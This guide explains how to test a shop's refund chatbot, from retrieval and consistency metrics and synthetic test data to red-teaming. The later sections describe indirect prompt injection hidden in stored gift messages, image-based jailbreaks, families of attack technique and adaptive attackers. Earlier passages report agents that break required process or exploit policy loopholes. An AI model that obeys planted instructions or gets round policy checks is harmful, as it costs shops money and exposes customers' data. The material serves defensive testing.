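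Questions within the assistant's job can be harder when its documents don't contain the answer. KnowOrNot, a tool from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, tests for this. It writes questions and answers from a set of documents, then removes the information piece by piece so the tester can see whether the model still answers. The shop could remove the passage on damaged goods and ask about the cracked kettle again. The assistant should then say it doesn't know or pass the customer to staff, even though a guess about a full refund might be right.

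An assistant that declined everything would pass all 40 cases. Anthropic therefore recommends testing both when a behaviour should occur and when it should not. The other 360 cases in the shop's test cover situations where the assistant should not decline, so a refusal counts as a failure.

### A right answer from the wrong document

So far, the shop has tested only the assistant's output. Component testing examines each part separately, which helps to locate the cause of a failure. According to IMDA, it can also reveal faults when the answer is correct. Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return headphones, and the retrieval component finds the page on kettles. Both products have a 30-day return period, so the reply is correct and passes the output test. If the shop later cuts the period for headphones to 14 days, the assistant will still tell customers they have 30.

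To test retrieval by itself, the shop lists the passages needed to answer each question and compares them with what the retrieval component finds. Recall is the share of needed passages that the component finds, and precision is the share of found passages that are needed. IMDA suggests giving priority to recall, because models tend to be good at ignoring irrelevant text. If recall is high but the answers are still poor, too much irrelevant text may be the cause. The shop can also switch a component off and rerun the full test to see how much the score changes.

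However, a missed page is not always a fault. Gupta and colleagues note that an answer can be correct while relying on a different page. The documentation assistant they tested scored 80.9% for correctness but found the designated page in only 61.5% of runs. If the shop's returns period appears in both its terms and its list of common questions, the test should accept either page.

### Checking whether the customer got the refund

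An assistant that can call tools might write "Your refund is on its way" without having called the refund tool. The shop should therefore check the order database after the conversation. For the kettle, the database should show one refund of $35 on the right order and no other change.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a test of this kind, *τ-bench*, with simulated retail and airline customers. They wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes allowed only one final state of the database. A program compares the actual state with the expected one and checks that the replies contain any required information, such as a price. The agent can reach that state by any route. A test that required one exact sequence of actions would fail many good runs, because agents vary their steps. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which agents used, on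 average, between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions over ten runs of the same question.

An agent can also reach the right end state while breaking the rules. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent could return an item without the customer's confirmation and still pass their test. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 120 customer-service tasks from six regulated fields, including banking and insurance. Across seven models, 69.3% of runs reached the right end state, but only 13.8% also followed the required process. For example, an agent might file a bank dispute correctly without telling the customer that the bank also needs written confirmation.

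The gap is so large partly because a single failed check fails the whole run, and regulated tasks have many rules. On retail and airline tasks, *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found violations in about 27% of GPT-5's successful runs. For a Mistral model, the figure was 76% on retail tasks and 78% on airline tasks. Even a rate of 27% would be a serious problem for a shop that checked only its database.

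Anthropic's guide includes a hypothetical refund task graded by both programs and a language model. The programs check that the refund went through, that the agent verified the customer's identity first and that the amount was no more than $100. The language model judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and followed the policy.

Each extra requirement can also cause a good run to fail. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, although the result was better for the customer. A shop might not want its assistant to look for loopholes in the returns policy, so a person should review such failures to decide whether the test or the assistant is wrong. The safest tests require only the steps that matter in themselves, such as checking identity before paying.

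### Running the same task again

If the assistant has a 90% chance of passing a task, its chance of passing five times in a row is 0.9^5, or 59%. Yao and colleagues use pass^k for the probability that all k attempts succeed. Under this measure, one failure in k attempts counts as failing the task, whereas an attacker in a vulnerability test needs only one success in k attempts.

To estimate pass^k for a task, they run it n times, count the c passes and calculate

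pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If the assistant passes 9 runs out of 10, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 126 of them avoid the failure, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed 90% into the power formula would give 59%, but with so few runs that method gives estimates that are too high on average.

The shop cannot apply the power formula to its overall score of 94%, because some tasks may be harder than others. If every task had a 94% chance of passing, the assistant would pass about 73% of them five times in a row. If it always passed 376 tasks and always failed the other 24, it would pass 94% of them five times in a row. Real results lie between these extremes. In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks in *τ-bench* on a single try and about 25% of them eight times in a row. If all the tasks had been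 equally hard, it would have passed only about 2% of them eight times in a row.

Newer models are far more accurate, but they can still be inconsistent on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96–98% correctly. When a model had to answer all four variants in a group correctly, four times each, the average fell to 85.8%, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

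Repeating a question accounted for little of this drop. On average, the five models answered 96.9% of questions correctly on a single try and 95.5% correctly on all four tries. When the strongest models failed any variant in a group, they usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly every time. A team with a limited budget may therefore learn more from rewording its test cases than from rerunning them.

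The refund assistant could do better or worse than these models. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly, so ordinary questions should be easier. But each of their questions needed only one reply and no tools, while a refund takes several steps that can each go wrong. Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, so if the assistant has to judge photographs of damaged goods, the shop should test that carefully.

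Tests of complete systems have also found large differences between runs. The assistant that Gupta and colleagues studied found the right page at least once in ten runs for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task and found that even recent ones were only modestly consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

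This variation also affects comparisons between versions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs each of six programming agents, whose scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across runs. If a new system prompt raises the shop's score from 94% to 96% in one run, the improvement may be due to chance.

How much weight pass^k deserves is debatable. The share of customers who get the right result depends only on the average pass rate, not on whether failures are spread over many tasks or concentrated in a few. For any task with some chance of failure, pass^k approaches zero as k grows, so a tester can make the figure look alarming by choosing a large k. But consistency matters more when nobody checks the result, as when the refund assistant pays up to $100 without asking staff. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably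 on the rest could be a useful aid to a person but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

Repeated runs also help the shop decide what to do about each failure. Suppose it runs its 80 refund cases five times each, and 62 pass every time, 6 fail every time and 12 give mixed results. The six consistent failures probably have a cause the shop can find, such as a missing document or a badly written tool. In the 12 mixed cases, two customers with the same complaint could get different refunds, so the shop might send such requests to its staff until the assistant is more consistent. For testers who lack the resources to repeat every case, IMDA suggests running the full set once and repeating a smaller part.

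## Generating test data for ordinary use

The shop needs several hundred test cases before any customer has used the assistant. Staff could write them by hand, but a language model can write them much faster from the shop's documents. These synthetic test sets help find weak spots and, within limits, compare versions of an application. However, an application usually does better on them than it does with real customers.

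### Why the shop cannot use a ready-made test

IMDA suggests using a public benchmark if it is well designed and represents the application's context. That may work for an assistant that answers questions about a country's laws. But no public benchmark covers this shop's returns policy, and passing the retail tasks in *τ-bench* shows only that an agent can follow another shop's rules.

Real questions would be better, but a new product has none. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested a chatbot for students at Warsaw University of Technology before its launch, so they had to collect questions through a survey, which produced 322 from 89 students. The shop already has old emails and chat logs. These make good seeds (the real examples from which a model generates more), but customers may write differently to a chatbot than to a person. The messages also contain names and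 addresses. *STELLAR-E* (Sordo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs no existing data, developed at Deutsche Bank because privacy rules make real records hard to use.

### From documents to test cases

The shop starts with the documents that the assistant will use, which supply the facts for the test data. It should remove outdated ones first, since a model will write a reference answer from last year's policy if given it. The shop also picks 20 or 30 real messages as seeds to show the model how customers write, and deletes the personal details from them.

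Next, the shop sets out a grid, because without one a model tends to write many versions of the most obvious questions. Eight topics, three levels of difficulty and four types of customer give 96 combinations, and four test cases for each would make 384. The shop can then weight the test results by how often customers raise each topic.

People who know the customers should choose the topics of the test questions. Kucia and Gawlik had Google's Gemini Notebook generate 1,851 questions from a university's documents. None of them fell into the category "academic calendar", which accounted for 7.5% of the questions students asked. Generating more would probably not have helped, because a random sample of 165 covered 93% of the categories found in all 1,851.

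The model then writes the questions from a passage that the customer hasn't seen, so its instructions must be worded carefully. *HybridRAG* (2026) prompts the model for questions that someone who has not seen the page might plausibly ask, and forbids quoting the text. *RARE* (2026) rejects any question that mentions "the document provided" or "the table above". Sordo and colleagues generate questions and answers in separate steps so that they can check each. A second model scores every question from 1 to 10, and those below 8 go back with comments for rewriting.

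Each reference answer should name the passage that supports it. To check that a question is answerable, the shop can give a different model only that passage and see whether it reaches the same answer.

A stricter filter keeps a question only if the search component finds its source passage. This removes some bad questions but also good ones that are hard to search for, which inflates the retrieval score. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of when systems should decline to answer, does not filter questions this way. It instead measures how often retrieval finds the right passage, which was in the top five results for 91.0% of answerable questions.

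Test data also needs a filter for duplicates, because 20 versions of one question count the same strength or weakness 20 times. Sordo and colleagues convert each question-and-answer pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discard any pair whose embedding is too close to another pair's.

Staff who know the policy should then read a random sample. If 5 of 50 sampled reference answers are wrong, about a tenth of the whole set is probably wrong too, and the shop needs to fix the generation step as well as those five answers. Staff should check every answer that involves paying money.

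Finally, the shop holds back part of the set, perhaps a third, until it is ready to decide on release, so that developers cannot tune the assistant to those cases. Questions about the same source passage should stay on the same side of the split, because fixing the assistant's answer to one may also fix its answer to another.

### One refund passage, three test cases

Suppose the shop's policy contains this passage: "If an item arrives damaged, tell us within 30 days of delivery and send a photograph. We refund the full price and pay the return postage. The money reaches you within five working days." The shop could make these cases from it:

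| Customer's message | Expected result |
|---|---|
| "My kettle came on 3 May with a cracked lid. It's now 20 May. Can I still get a refund, and who pays the postage?" | Yes, a full refund, and the shop pays the postage. The reply asks for a photograph. |
| "kettle broken want money back" | The assistant asks for the order number and whether the kettle was broken on arrival. It promises nothing yet. |
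| "The cracked kettle leaked and ruined my worktop. Will you pay for that?" | The assistant explains that it cannot tell from the policy and passes the customer to staff. It neither promises nor refuses payment. |

A model will write plenty of specific questions like the one about 3 May, but it has to be told to write vague ones. The reference for a vague question is a sensible next step instead of an answer. The judge should also accept a conditional reply, such as "If it arrived broken, you can have a full refund."

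For the worktop question, the shop must check that no other document contains the answer, since its terms of sale might have a clause on damage to property. *DeclineCraft* writes such questions more systematically, by taking facts from documents newer than the system's collection and checking that the three most similar passages in the collection do not state them. The shop could do the same with a policy for business customers that the assistant has not been given.

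Unanswerable questions should also be worded like the answerable ones. If they all mention ruined furniture or compensation, an assistant could score well by declining whenever it sees those words. *DeclineCraft* therefore trains a simple program to guess from the words alone whether a question is answerable. If the program does no better than chance, the wording doesn't reveal which questions are answerable.

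*Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) uses a method that needs fewer resources. It supplies five irrelevant documents with a question and tests whether the model detects that they are irrelevant.

### Whether synthetic questions pick the same winner

A team choosing between two versions of its assistant needs to know whether synthetic questions would lead it to the same choice as real ones. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested this on applications that answer from retrieved documents, using four datasets. SQuAD and ASQA are public sets of questions about Wikipedia articles. Launchpad and Sales contained real questions that users had asked internal chatbots at the software company Pega, with corrected answers. Each dataset had 94 to 100 human questions, and GPT-4o wrote 100 synthetic ones to match.

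One experiment compared four systems that used the same model but different retrieval settings. They retrieved up to one passage, five passages, ten passages, or ten with no minimum for how well the passages matched the question. The other experiment kept retrieval the same and compared five models for writing the answers: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model, which was missing from the Sales test.

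Van Elburg and colleagues ranked the systems on the human and the synthetic questions and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

tau = (A − D) / (A + D).

A is the number of pairs of systems ranked in the same order on both question sets, and D is the number ranked in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Four systems form six pairs, so one disagreement gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

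When retrieval settings varied, agreement was mostly good. Averaged over the datasets, tau was 0.84 when BLEU scored the answers, and 0.67 both with ROUGE, another measure of shared wording, and with a measure of similar meaning. The exception was context precision, which measures whether the most relevant passages come first. Its tau was only 0.08. The top passage was usually enough for the synthetic questions, but on most of the human sets the system limited to one passage did clearly worse. A team with only synthetic questions could therefore underestimate how much its system needs to retrieve.

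When the model varied, the rankings often disagreed, and some values of tau were negative. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the synthetic questions were simpler and more specific, and that GPT-4o may have had an advantage on questions it had written. They did not test either explanation. In the retrieval experiment, the systems also scored consistently higher on synthetic questions than on human ones.

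The study compared only four or five systems, so it reports no significance tests. A random ranking of four systems has a 1 in 6 chance of reaching a tau of at least 0.67. Agreement across several datasets and measures makes luck a less likely explanation. But the settings differed in an obvious way, with more passages generally giving better answers, so the result is weaker evidence for a choice between, say, six passages and seven.

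Kucia and Gawlik found that a synthetic set can also mislead a team about retrieval. They compared search by meaning alone, in two databases, with a hybrid that also matches keywords. On the synthetic questions, the hybrid had the right page among its top five results 89.6% of the time, compared with 82.0% and 84.9% for the other two. On the students' questions, all three scored between 52.7% and 54.5%. The hybrid took 2.7 seconds per question and the fastest alternative took 0.33 seconds, so a team relying on the synthetic set would have chosen a much slower system for no gain.

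The students' questions averaged 6.8 words (one was just "Timetable?") and the generator's averaged 15.7. The students also asked about the same few things. Returning the five most requested pages for every question would have scored 54.5%, as high as the best system. These figures cover only 165 of the 322 questions. The other 157 were too vague or needed live or personal data, and the synthetic set contained nothing like them. However, the students' questions came from a survey. The generator also ran on its default settings, so better instructions might have narrowed the gap.

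Real search logs show a similar mismatch. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) studied the online Danish National Encyclopedia, where a language model can expand or rewrite a query before the search. Synthetic queries implied that over 90% of searches needed this slow extra step. Only 27.8% of real queries needed it, because ordinary hybrid search found documents for the rest. Those documents were not necessarily the right ones, but a model judge rated the resulting answers almost as highly as those from the slowest method.

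The synthetic queries made keyword matching look less useful than it was for the encyclopedia's real users, but more useful than it was in Warsaw. The shop therefore cannot correct for the bias with a simple rule. Shortening the questions may not be enough either. When Hussain and Nielbo had a model rewrite the synthetic queries as keyword phrases, the share of queries for which the slowest method found documents was still 32.9 percentage points higher than for hybrid search, compared with 14.2 points for real queries.

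### Questions a model can answer from memory

A question tests retrieval only if the model needs the document to answer it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, gave models the questions from three public benchmarks without any documents. They also tried two ways of making new questions. In direct generation, GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and documents, with instructions to make the documents necessary for answering the questions. In the other, it replaced the names in the original questions and documents with invented ones, so that a real reggae band became "Mellow Vibes Harmony". The system then asked a model each question three times without documents and rejected the question if any answer was right.

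GPT-5 answered this share of the questions correctly with no documents:

| Benchmark | Original | Direct generation | Replaced names |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 50.0% | 19.0% | 1.4% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 62.9% | 39.0% | 11.4% |
| QASC | 75.0% | 32.0% | 14.0% |

QASC is multiple-choice, so some of those answers could be guesses. Direct generation failed partly because the generator kept choosing famous subjects, such as the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*.

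Memory can hide differences between retrieval methods. With GPT-5, four methods scored within 3 percentage points of one another on the original HotpotQA questions and almost 18 points apart on the version with replaced names. But replacing names may also damage questions. Even with the correct documents, GPT-5 scored 43.2% on the new HotpotQA questions, compared with 83.8% on the originals. Liu and colleagues designed the replacements to preserve difficulty, so either GPT-5 had been relying partly on memory even when it had the documents, or some of the new questions were faulty.

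Filtering out questions that models can answer from memory is simpler. *RECON* (2026), a test of agents' memory, tried 1,604 questions on three models without the source material and removed 190. But such a filter goes out of date. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) filtered its questions with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but the newer Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could answer some of the remaining questions. A team that changes its model should run the filter again.

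A model is unlikely to have memorised a small shop's returns policy, but it could easily guess "30 days" because many shops use that period. The shop can change the period to 23 days in a test copy. If the assistant still answers 30, it has not used the document. The shop should remove easily guessed questions from its retrieval test but keep them in the capability evaluation, because customers will ask them.

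### Custom sets in more than one language

Sordo and colleagues tested whether generated question sets can replace human-written ones in English and Italian. Their system needs only a list of question types and a language. It generates topics, questions and answers, rewrites the questions to make them harder and removes near-duplicates. They used it to imitate Mintaka, a human-written question set with professional translations, and took 1,500 questions from each version. A strong and a weak model answered them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers out of 10.

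| Model and language | Human-written set | Synthetic set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, English | 8.17 | 8.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Italian | 8.00 | 8.58 |
| Llama 2 13B, English | 5.69 | 6.78 |
| Llama 2 13B, Italian | 4.28 | 4.35 |

The synthetic sets were easier in every case, even after the step that made questions harder. Without that step and the removal of near-duplicates, Gemini's English score was 9.43. The English set also raised the weak model's score more than the strong model's, which made the gap between them look smaller than it was.

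Machine translation of the human-written English set into Italian worked at least as well. Gemini scored 8.23 on it and Llama 4.20, both close to their scores on the professional translation. A team that already has good English test cases might therefore do better to translate them than to generate new ones in Italian, if an Italian speaker checks for rules and expressions that do not work in Italian. The study used only one benchmark, Gemini models wrote the questions and graded the answers, and one of the two models tested was also a Gemini model.

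### Simulated customers

A language model that plays the customer in a longer conversation may not behave like a real person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people who played the same customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from *τ-bench*. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent look more successful than it was with people.

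Simulated customers were easier to serve than human ones. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulators also tended to give a name, email address and order number all at once, while a person might write only that they need help with a return.

The choice of simulator also affects the score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer instead of Sonnet 3.7. If the shop updates its simulated customer between two tests, it may mistake a higher score for an improvement in the assistant.

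A single simulated customer can also hide differences between groups of users. In the same study, American participants who spoke Standard American English succeeded in 50.6% of their tasks, and speakers of African American Vernacular English in 39.4%. The simulation's predictions were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of those with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. With people, the user was usually at fault. This may overstate how often real customers are at fault, because the participants were following someone else's instructions and could misread them. Of the conversations that failed the automatic check in the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants considered 70.6%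 successful. Some of the gap between people and simulators may therefore come from people who strayed from the script. Neither study observed customers with orders of their own.

Attempts to improve the simulator's instructions have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. It made some behaviour more human, but their overall realism index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Seshadri and colleagues had some success telling simulated customers to be less polite. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tested simulators that received profiles of individual users. According to Zhou and colleagues, these simulators agreed better with human ratings.

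Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the shop's new version beats the old one with simulated customers but not with people, the shop should rely on the results from people.

### When a model writes its own exam

If the same model writes the test and powers the assistant, the score may be too high. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write questions in mathematics and in general academic subjects. They divided each model's score by the average for all seven, both on these questions and on human-written ones. A model's ratio was higher on its own questions than on the human-written ones, by an average of 0.10 in mathematics and 0.06 in the academic subjects. A model of average ability would therefore appear about 10% better than average on its own mathematics test.

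Wrong reference answers were the main cause, accounting for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in the other subjects. A model that writes a wrong reference answer is likely to make the same mistake when it is tested. For example, if the shop's model misreads the policy and writes "ten working days" in the reference answer, an assistant that uses the same model may repeat the error and pass.

The bias grows if the model also grades the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts, translate them and rank the translations. On average, each model ranked itself first. When an independent program did the grading, Claude's advantage on its own texts fell from 0.55 to 0.09 of a place in the ranking. These tests mostly used languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. In major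 languages, all three models translated almost perfectly, which made any bias hard to measure, so the result may not apply to an English-speaking shop.

Other studies found no such advantage. *DevBench* (2026) had models from three companies write 684 programming tasks each, and saw no sign that models did better on tasks written by a model from their own company. The three sets also ranked models in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.91. In *RoleConflictBench* (2025), which tests judgement in social dilemmas, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than GPT-4.1 even on scenarios that GPT-4.1 had written. *DevBench* validated its tasks and had people review them, which would have removed many of the wrong answers that caused most of the bias in *Silencer*.

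Mixing several generators can also help. Yuan and colleagues had models rephrase one another's questions and compare their answers before correcting the answer key. They then gave less weight to question sets whose results disagreed with the rest. This raised the average correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. The shop can get much of the benefit by having staff check the reference answers and using a model from a different company to write the questions.

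### What still needs real questions

If the assistant passes 94% of the synthetic cases, the shop can't conclude that 94% of customers will get the right answer. There is no standard correction either. Retrieval scores in Warsaw were 29 to 37 percentage points lower on real questions, while the scores in *STELLAR-E* differed by 0.07 to 1.09 points out of 10.

The individual failures are more informative than the average score. If the assistant gets all eight questions about gift cards wrong, the page on gift cards is probably missing or unclear, and customers will have trouble however they phrase their questions. A synthetic set also works reasonably well for comparing two versions of the assistant that use the same model, such as before and after a change to the retrieval settings, if its questions resemble those of customers. If the shop is choosing between models, it should confirm the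 result on real questions.

To estimate accuracy in use, the shop needs a representative sample of real messages. Before launch, it can approximate one with a survey or a small customer trial. Kucia and Gawlik recommend comparing even a small sample with the synthetic set before running any tests. The shop would compare the topics, the length of the questions, the documents needed to answer them and the number of questions those documents can't answer. If a quarter of the trial customers' messages ask "where is my parcel" and the synthetic set has only three such cases, the shop can add more. After launch, it can draw its main test set from customers' messages and generate cases only for rare topics and policies not yet in effect.

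## Testing what the application can be made to do

A vulnerability test starts with the harm the shop wants to prevent and works backwards to the messages that could cause it. The shop works out who might attack the assistant and how their text could reach the model, then sets a time limit for its testers. The testers attack the complete assistant, repeat every attack that works and rank the weaknesses by the damage they could do.

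### Choosing the forbidden results

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from possible harms instead of methods of attack, because the findings are more likely to matter in practice. The possible harms depend on what the application can do and where people use it. An assistant that only answered questions could make a false promise, but the shop's assistant can also pay out money and look up addresses. The shop might choose 30 attack goals: 12 about money, 10 about personal data, 5 about promises that the policy does not contain, and 3 about offensive or dangerous content.

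Each goal must be specific enough for a program or a person to check. "Leaks personal data" is too vague. The shop can put a fictitious customer with a unique address in the test database. An attack then succeeds if that address appears in a reply to anyone else, or in a tool call that sends data out. For goals about money, a program can check the order database, for example to see whether the refunds on one order total more than the customer paid.

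### Who might attack, and where their text enters

Anyone can type into the chat window. Customers can also attach photographs and documents, and gift senders can write a message that the shop stores with the order. Suppliers write product descriptions that the assistant may retrieve. The shop should list these groups and note what each can write, what they know about the assistant and which parts of the application will process their text. The list should include honest customers, since someone who mistypes an order number might see a stranger's address.

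In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types hostile instructions into the chat. In an indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in other content that the application reads, such as the gift message. IMDA points out that a filter on users' messages may not stop the indirect kind. Suppose the person who received the gift asks, "Where is the rest of my order?" The filter lets this harmless question through. The assistant then looks up the order, and the lookup tool returns the gift message with the hostile instructions, which the filter doesn't check because they did not come from the user. The shop would also need to check documents and tool results before the model reads them.

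To test for indirect injection, IMDA suggests listing the outside sources the application reads, planting hostile text in a few ordinary-looking items, and sending normal requests that make the application read them. The application passes if it treats the planted text as information and does not act on it. Where this is hard to set up, testers can insert the text directly at the point where the model would receive it, which is quicker but bypasses any filters along the way.

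The public competition of spring 2025 suggests that testing only through the chat window would miss a lot. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that 27.1% of indirect attacks succeeded, compared with 5.7% of direct ones. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the figures were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose their own targets and methods, so the two groups of attacks were not equally difficult, but the gap is very large.

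Image inputs need testing as well. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a model that accepted text and images. It usually refused to help with illegal activities when testers typed the request, but often complied when they put the instructions in an image. A shop that asks customers for pictures of broken kettles lets attackers try the same method.

### Microsoft's scheme applied to the refund assistant

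Microsoft's red team describes each finding in terms of the system, the actor, the technique, the weakness and the impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises email (the system). A scammer (the actor) sends a message with hidden instructions (the technique). The model has trouble telling instructions from data (the weakness), so it shows the user a malicious link, which might install harmful software (the impact).

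Three possible findings for the refund assistant would look like this:

| | False approval | Planted gift message | Mistyped order number |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The assistant and its refund tool | The assistant and its order lookup | The assistant and its order lookup |
| Actor | A customer who wants an undeserved refund | A scammer who sends someone a cheap gift | An honest customer |
| Technique | Claims that a manager has agreed, and changes the story after each refusal | Indirect prompt injection | None |
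| Weakness | Only the model checks whether the policy allows the refund | The model follows instructions in stored text | The lookup does not check who is asking |
| Impact | The shop loses up to $100 | The recipient gets a link to a fake payment page | The customer sees a stranger's address |

Recording the weakness separately from the technique helps the shop choose a good fix. If its notes contained only the fraudster's wording, developers might add a rule against that wording, and the next fraudster would use another. The third finding suggests changing the lookup tool so that it returns only the logged-in customer's orders. That would help the honest customer and block many deliberate attempts to obtain addresses.

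Bullwinkel and colleagues go further and advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted text may produce any output, including any private information it has received. On that assumption, the lookup tool should never return another customer's address to the model, even if the system prompt includes an instruction not to reveal it.

Some weaknesses have little to do with the model. In one Microsoft operation, an outdated component in a video-processing application could have let an attacker access internal systems with a specially made video file. Testers who sent only chat messages would not have found this weakness.

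### How much effort to allow

The attack budget is the number of attempts, the time and the information that the shop gives its testers. A small budget can make a vulnerable application look secure. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 online challenges to defeat a language model's safeguards. Only 2.0% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they took on.

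*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a similar effect of repetition. When the competition's organisers replayed a selection of strong attacks, using one attack per forbidden behaviour succeeded for 20–60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attacks per behaviour, the figure was close to 100% for most models. A beginner would need more attempts, because these attacks had already worked in the competition.

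No amount of testing can prove that an attack is impossible, and Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that the practical aim is to make attacks cost more than the attacker stands to gain. A fraudster would not spend a week on one $100 refund, but might spend a week on a method that works on every order or can be sold. The shop should therefore base its testing budget on the value of a reusable method rather than a single refund.

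Testers often get more information than a real attacker would have. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants could read the conversation that led up to their attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, so the organisers treat their results as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. Giving the shop's testers the system prompt and a list of tools is still sensible, because it saves them time and attackers may eventually work out both.

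In this example, an automated tester can send up to 200 messages for each of the 30 goals, split across any number of conversations. Two experienced people then have three days each to test the application.

### Families of attack technique

An attack technique is the manner of asking for a forbidden result. IMDA groups the techniques into families:

- Some attacks try to replace the application's earlier instructions with new ones.
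- Some disguise a request with codes, odd spellings or another language, or split it into parts.
- Some place the request inside a story, a game or a supposed test mode.
- Some put pressure on the assistant, for example by claiming authority or urgency.
- Some begin with harmless questions and move towards the goal over many messages.
- Some bury the request in a very long text, or ask for an output format that would hide the forbidden content.

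The shop should try several families on each goal, because an assistant that resists one may give way to another. It should also test every language that its customers use, because it can't tell in advance whether safeguards that work in one language will work in the others. IMDA describes a test by the security firm Vulcan of a manufacturer's internal chatbot, in which safeguards that worked in English failed in Chinese. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that for Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models, safety training in English carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch.

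Testers should try simple techniques first, since real attackers use them most. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that these often work as well as methods that calculate an attack from the model's internal numbers, which outsiders usually can't see. Microsoft's testers also combine simple steps. In one operation, they got an application to reveal its internal functions and write a program that used them, then ran the program to extract private data. Testers who scored each message separately might have recorded the first step as a minor leak.

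### Stored attacks, automated testers and people

A fixed attack set is a list of hostile inputs that testers write or collect in advance. The shop could pair each of its 30 goals with ten known techniques and run the resulting 300 attacks overnight. Repeating them after every change takes little effort and shows whether an old weakness has come back, but the inputs stay the same even when the application refuses them.

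*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Earlier tests with fixed or weak attacks had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

The gap persists in newer models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested bare models with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed templates succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5, with about 47,000 attempts on each model. An automated tester that revised its attacks based on the models' replies got harmful answers to 8.5% and 5.0% of the requests, respectively. Part of this difference arises because the study counted each of the six templates per request as a separate attempt but counted a whole adaptive search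 as one. Even if every successful template had worked on a different request, the templates would have succeeded on only 1.0% of the requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5.

OpenAI saw the same pattern with GPT-5.6. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, replayed the attacks that people had written for the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues. None worked, though the judge wrongly marked one as a success. In the same scenarios, OpenAI's adaptive tester, GPT-Red, still had a success rate of just under 4%. OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so a different attacker might do better. On the other hand, the test left out a finished product's filters and other safeguards.

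In an automated adaptive tester, a language model usually writes an attack, reads the reply and tries again, while a judge scores each result. Changi Airport in Singapore used one on AskMax, a chatbot that answers travellers' questions on topics such as check-in and transport. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes the test, in which a tool from the French firm PRISM Eval sent about 27,000 hostile prompts to a copy of the chatbot. The prompts covered six areas, including misinformation, hate and illegal activities. A person taking two minutes per prompt would have needed 900 hours.

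Even with the tool, the airport's team and PRISM Eval each spent about 50 hours on preparation, coordination and reports. The chatbot's developer needed about another week to build, test and document a connection between the two systems. An upgrade to PRISM Eval's platform during the test also made earlier scripts unusable. A small shop can expect similar work, although it could reuse the connection for later tests.

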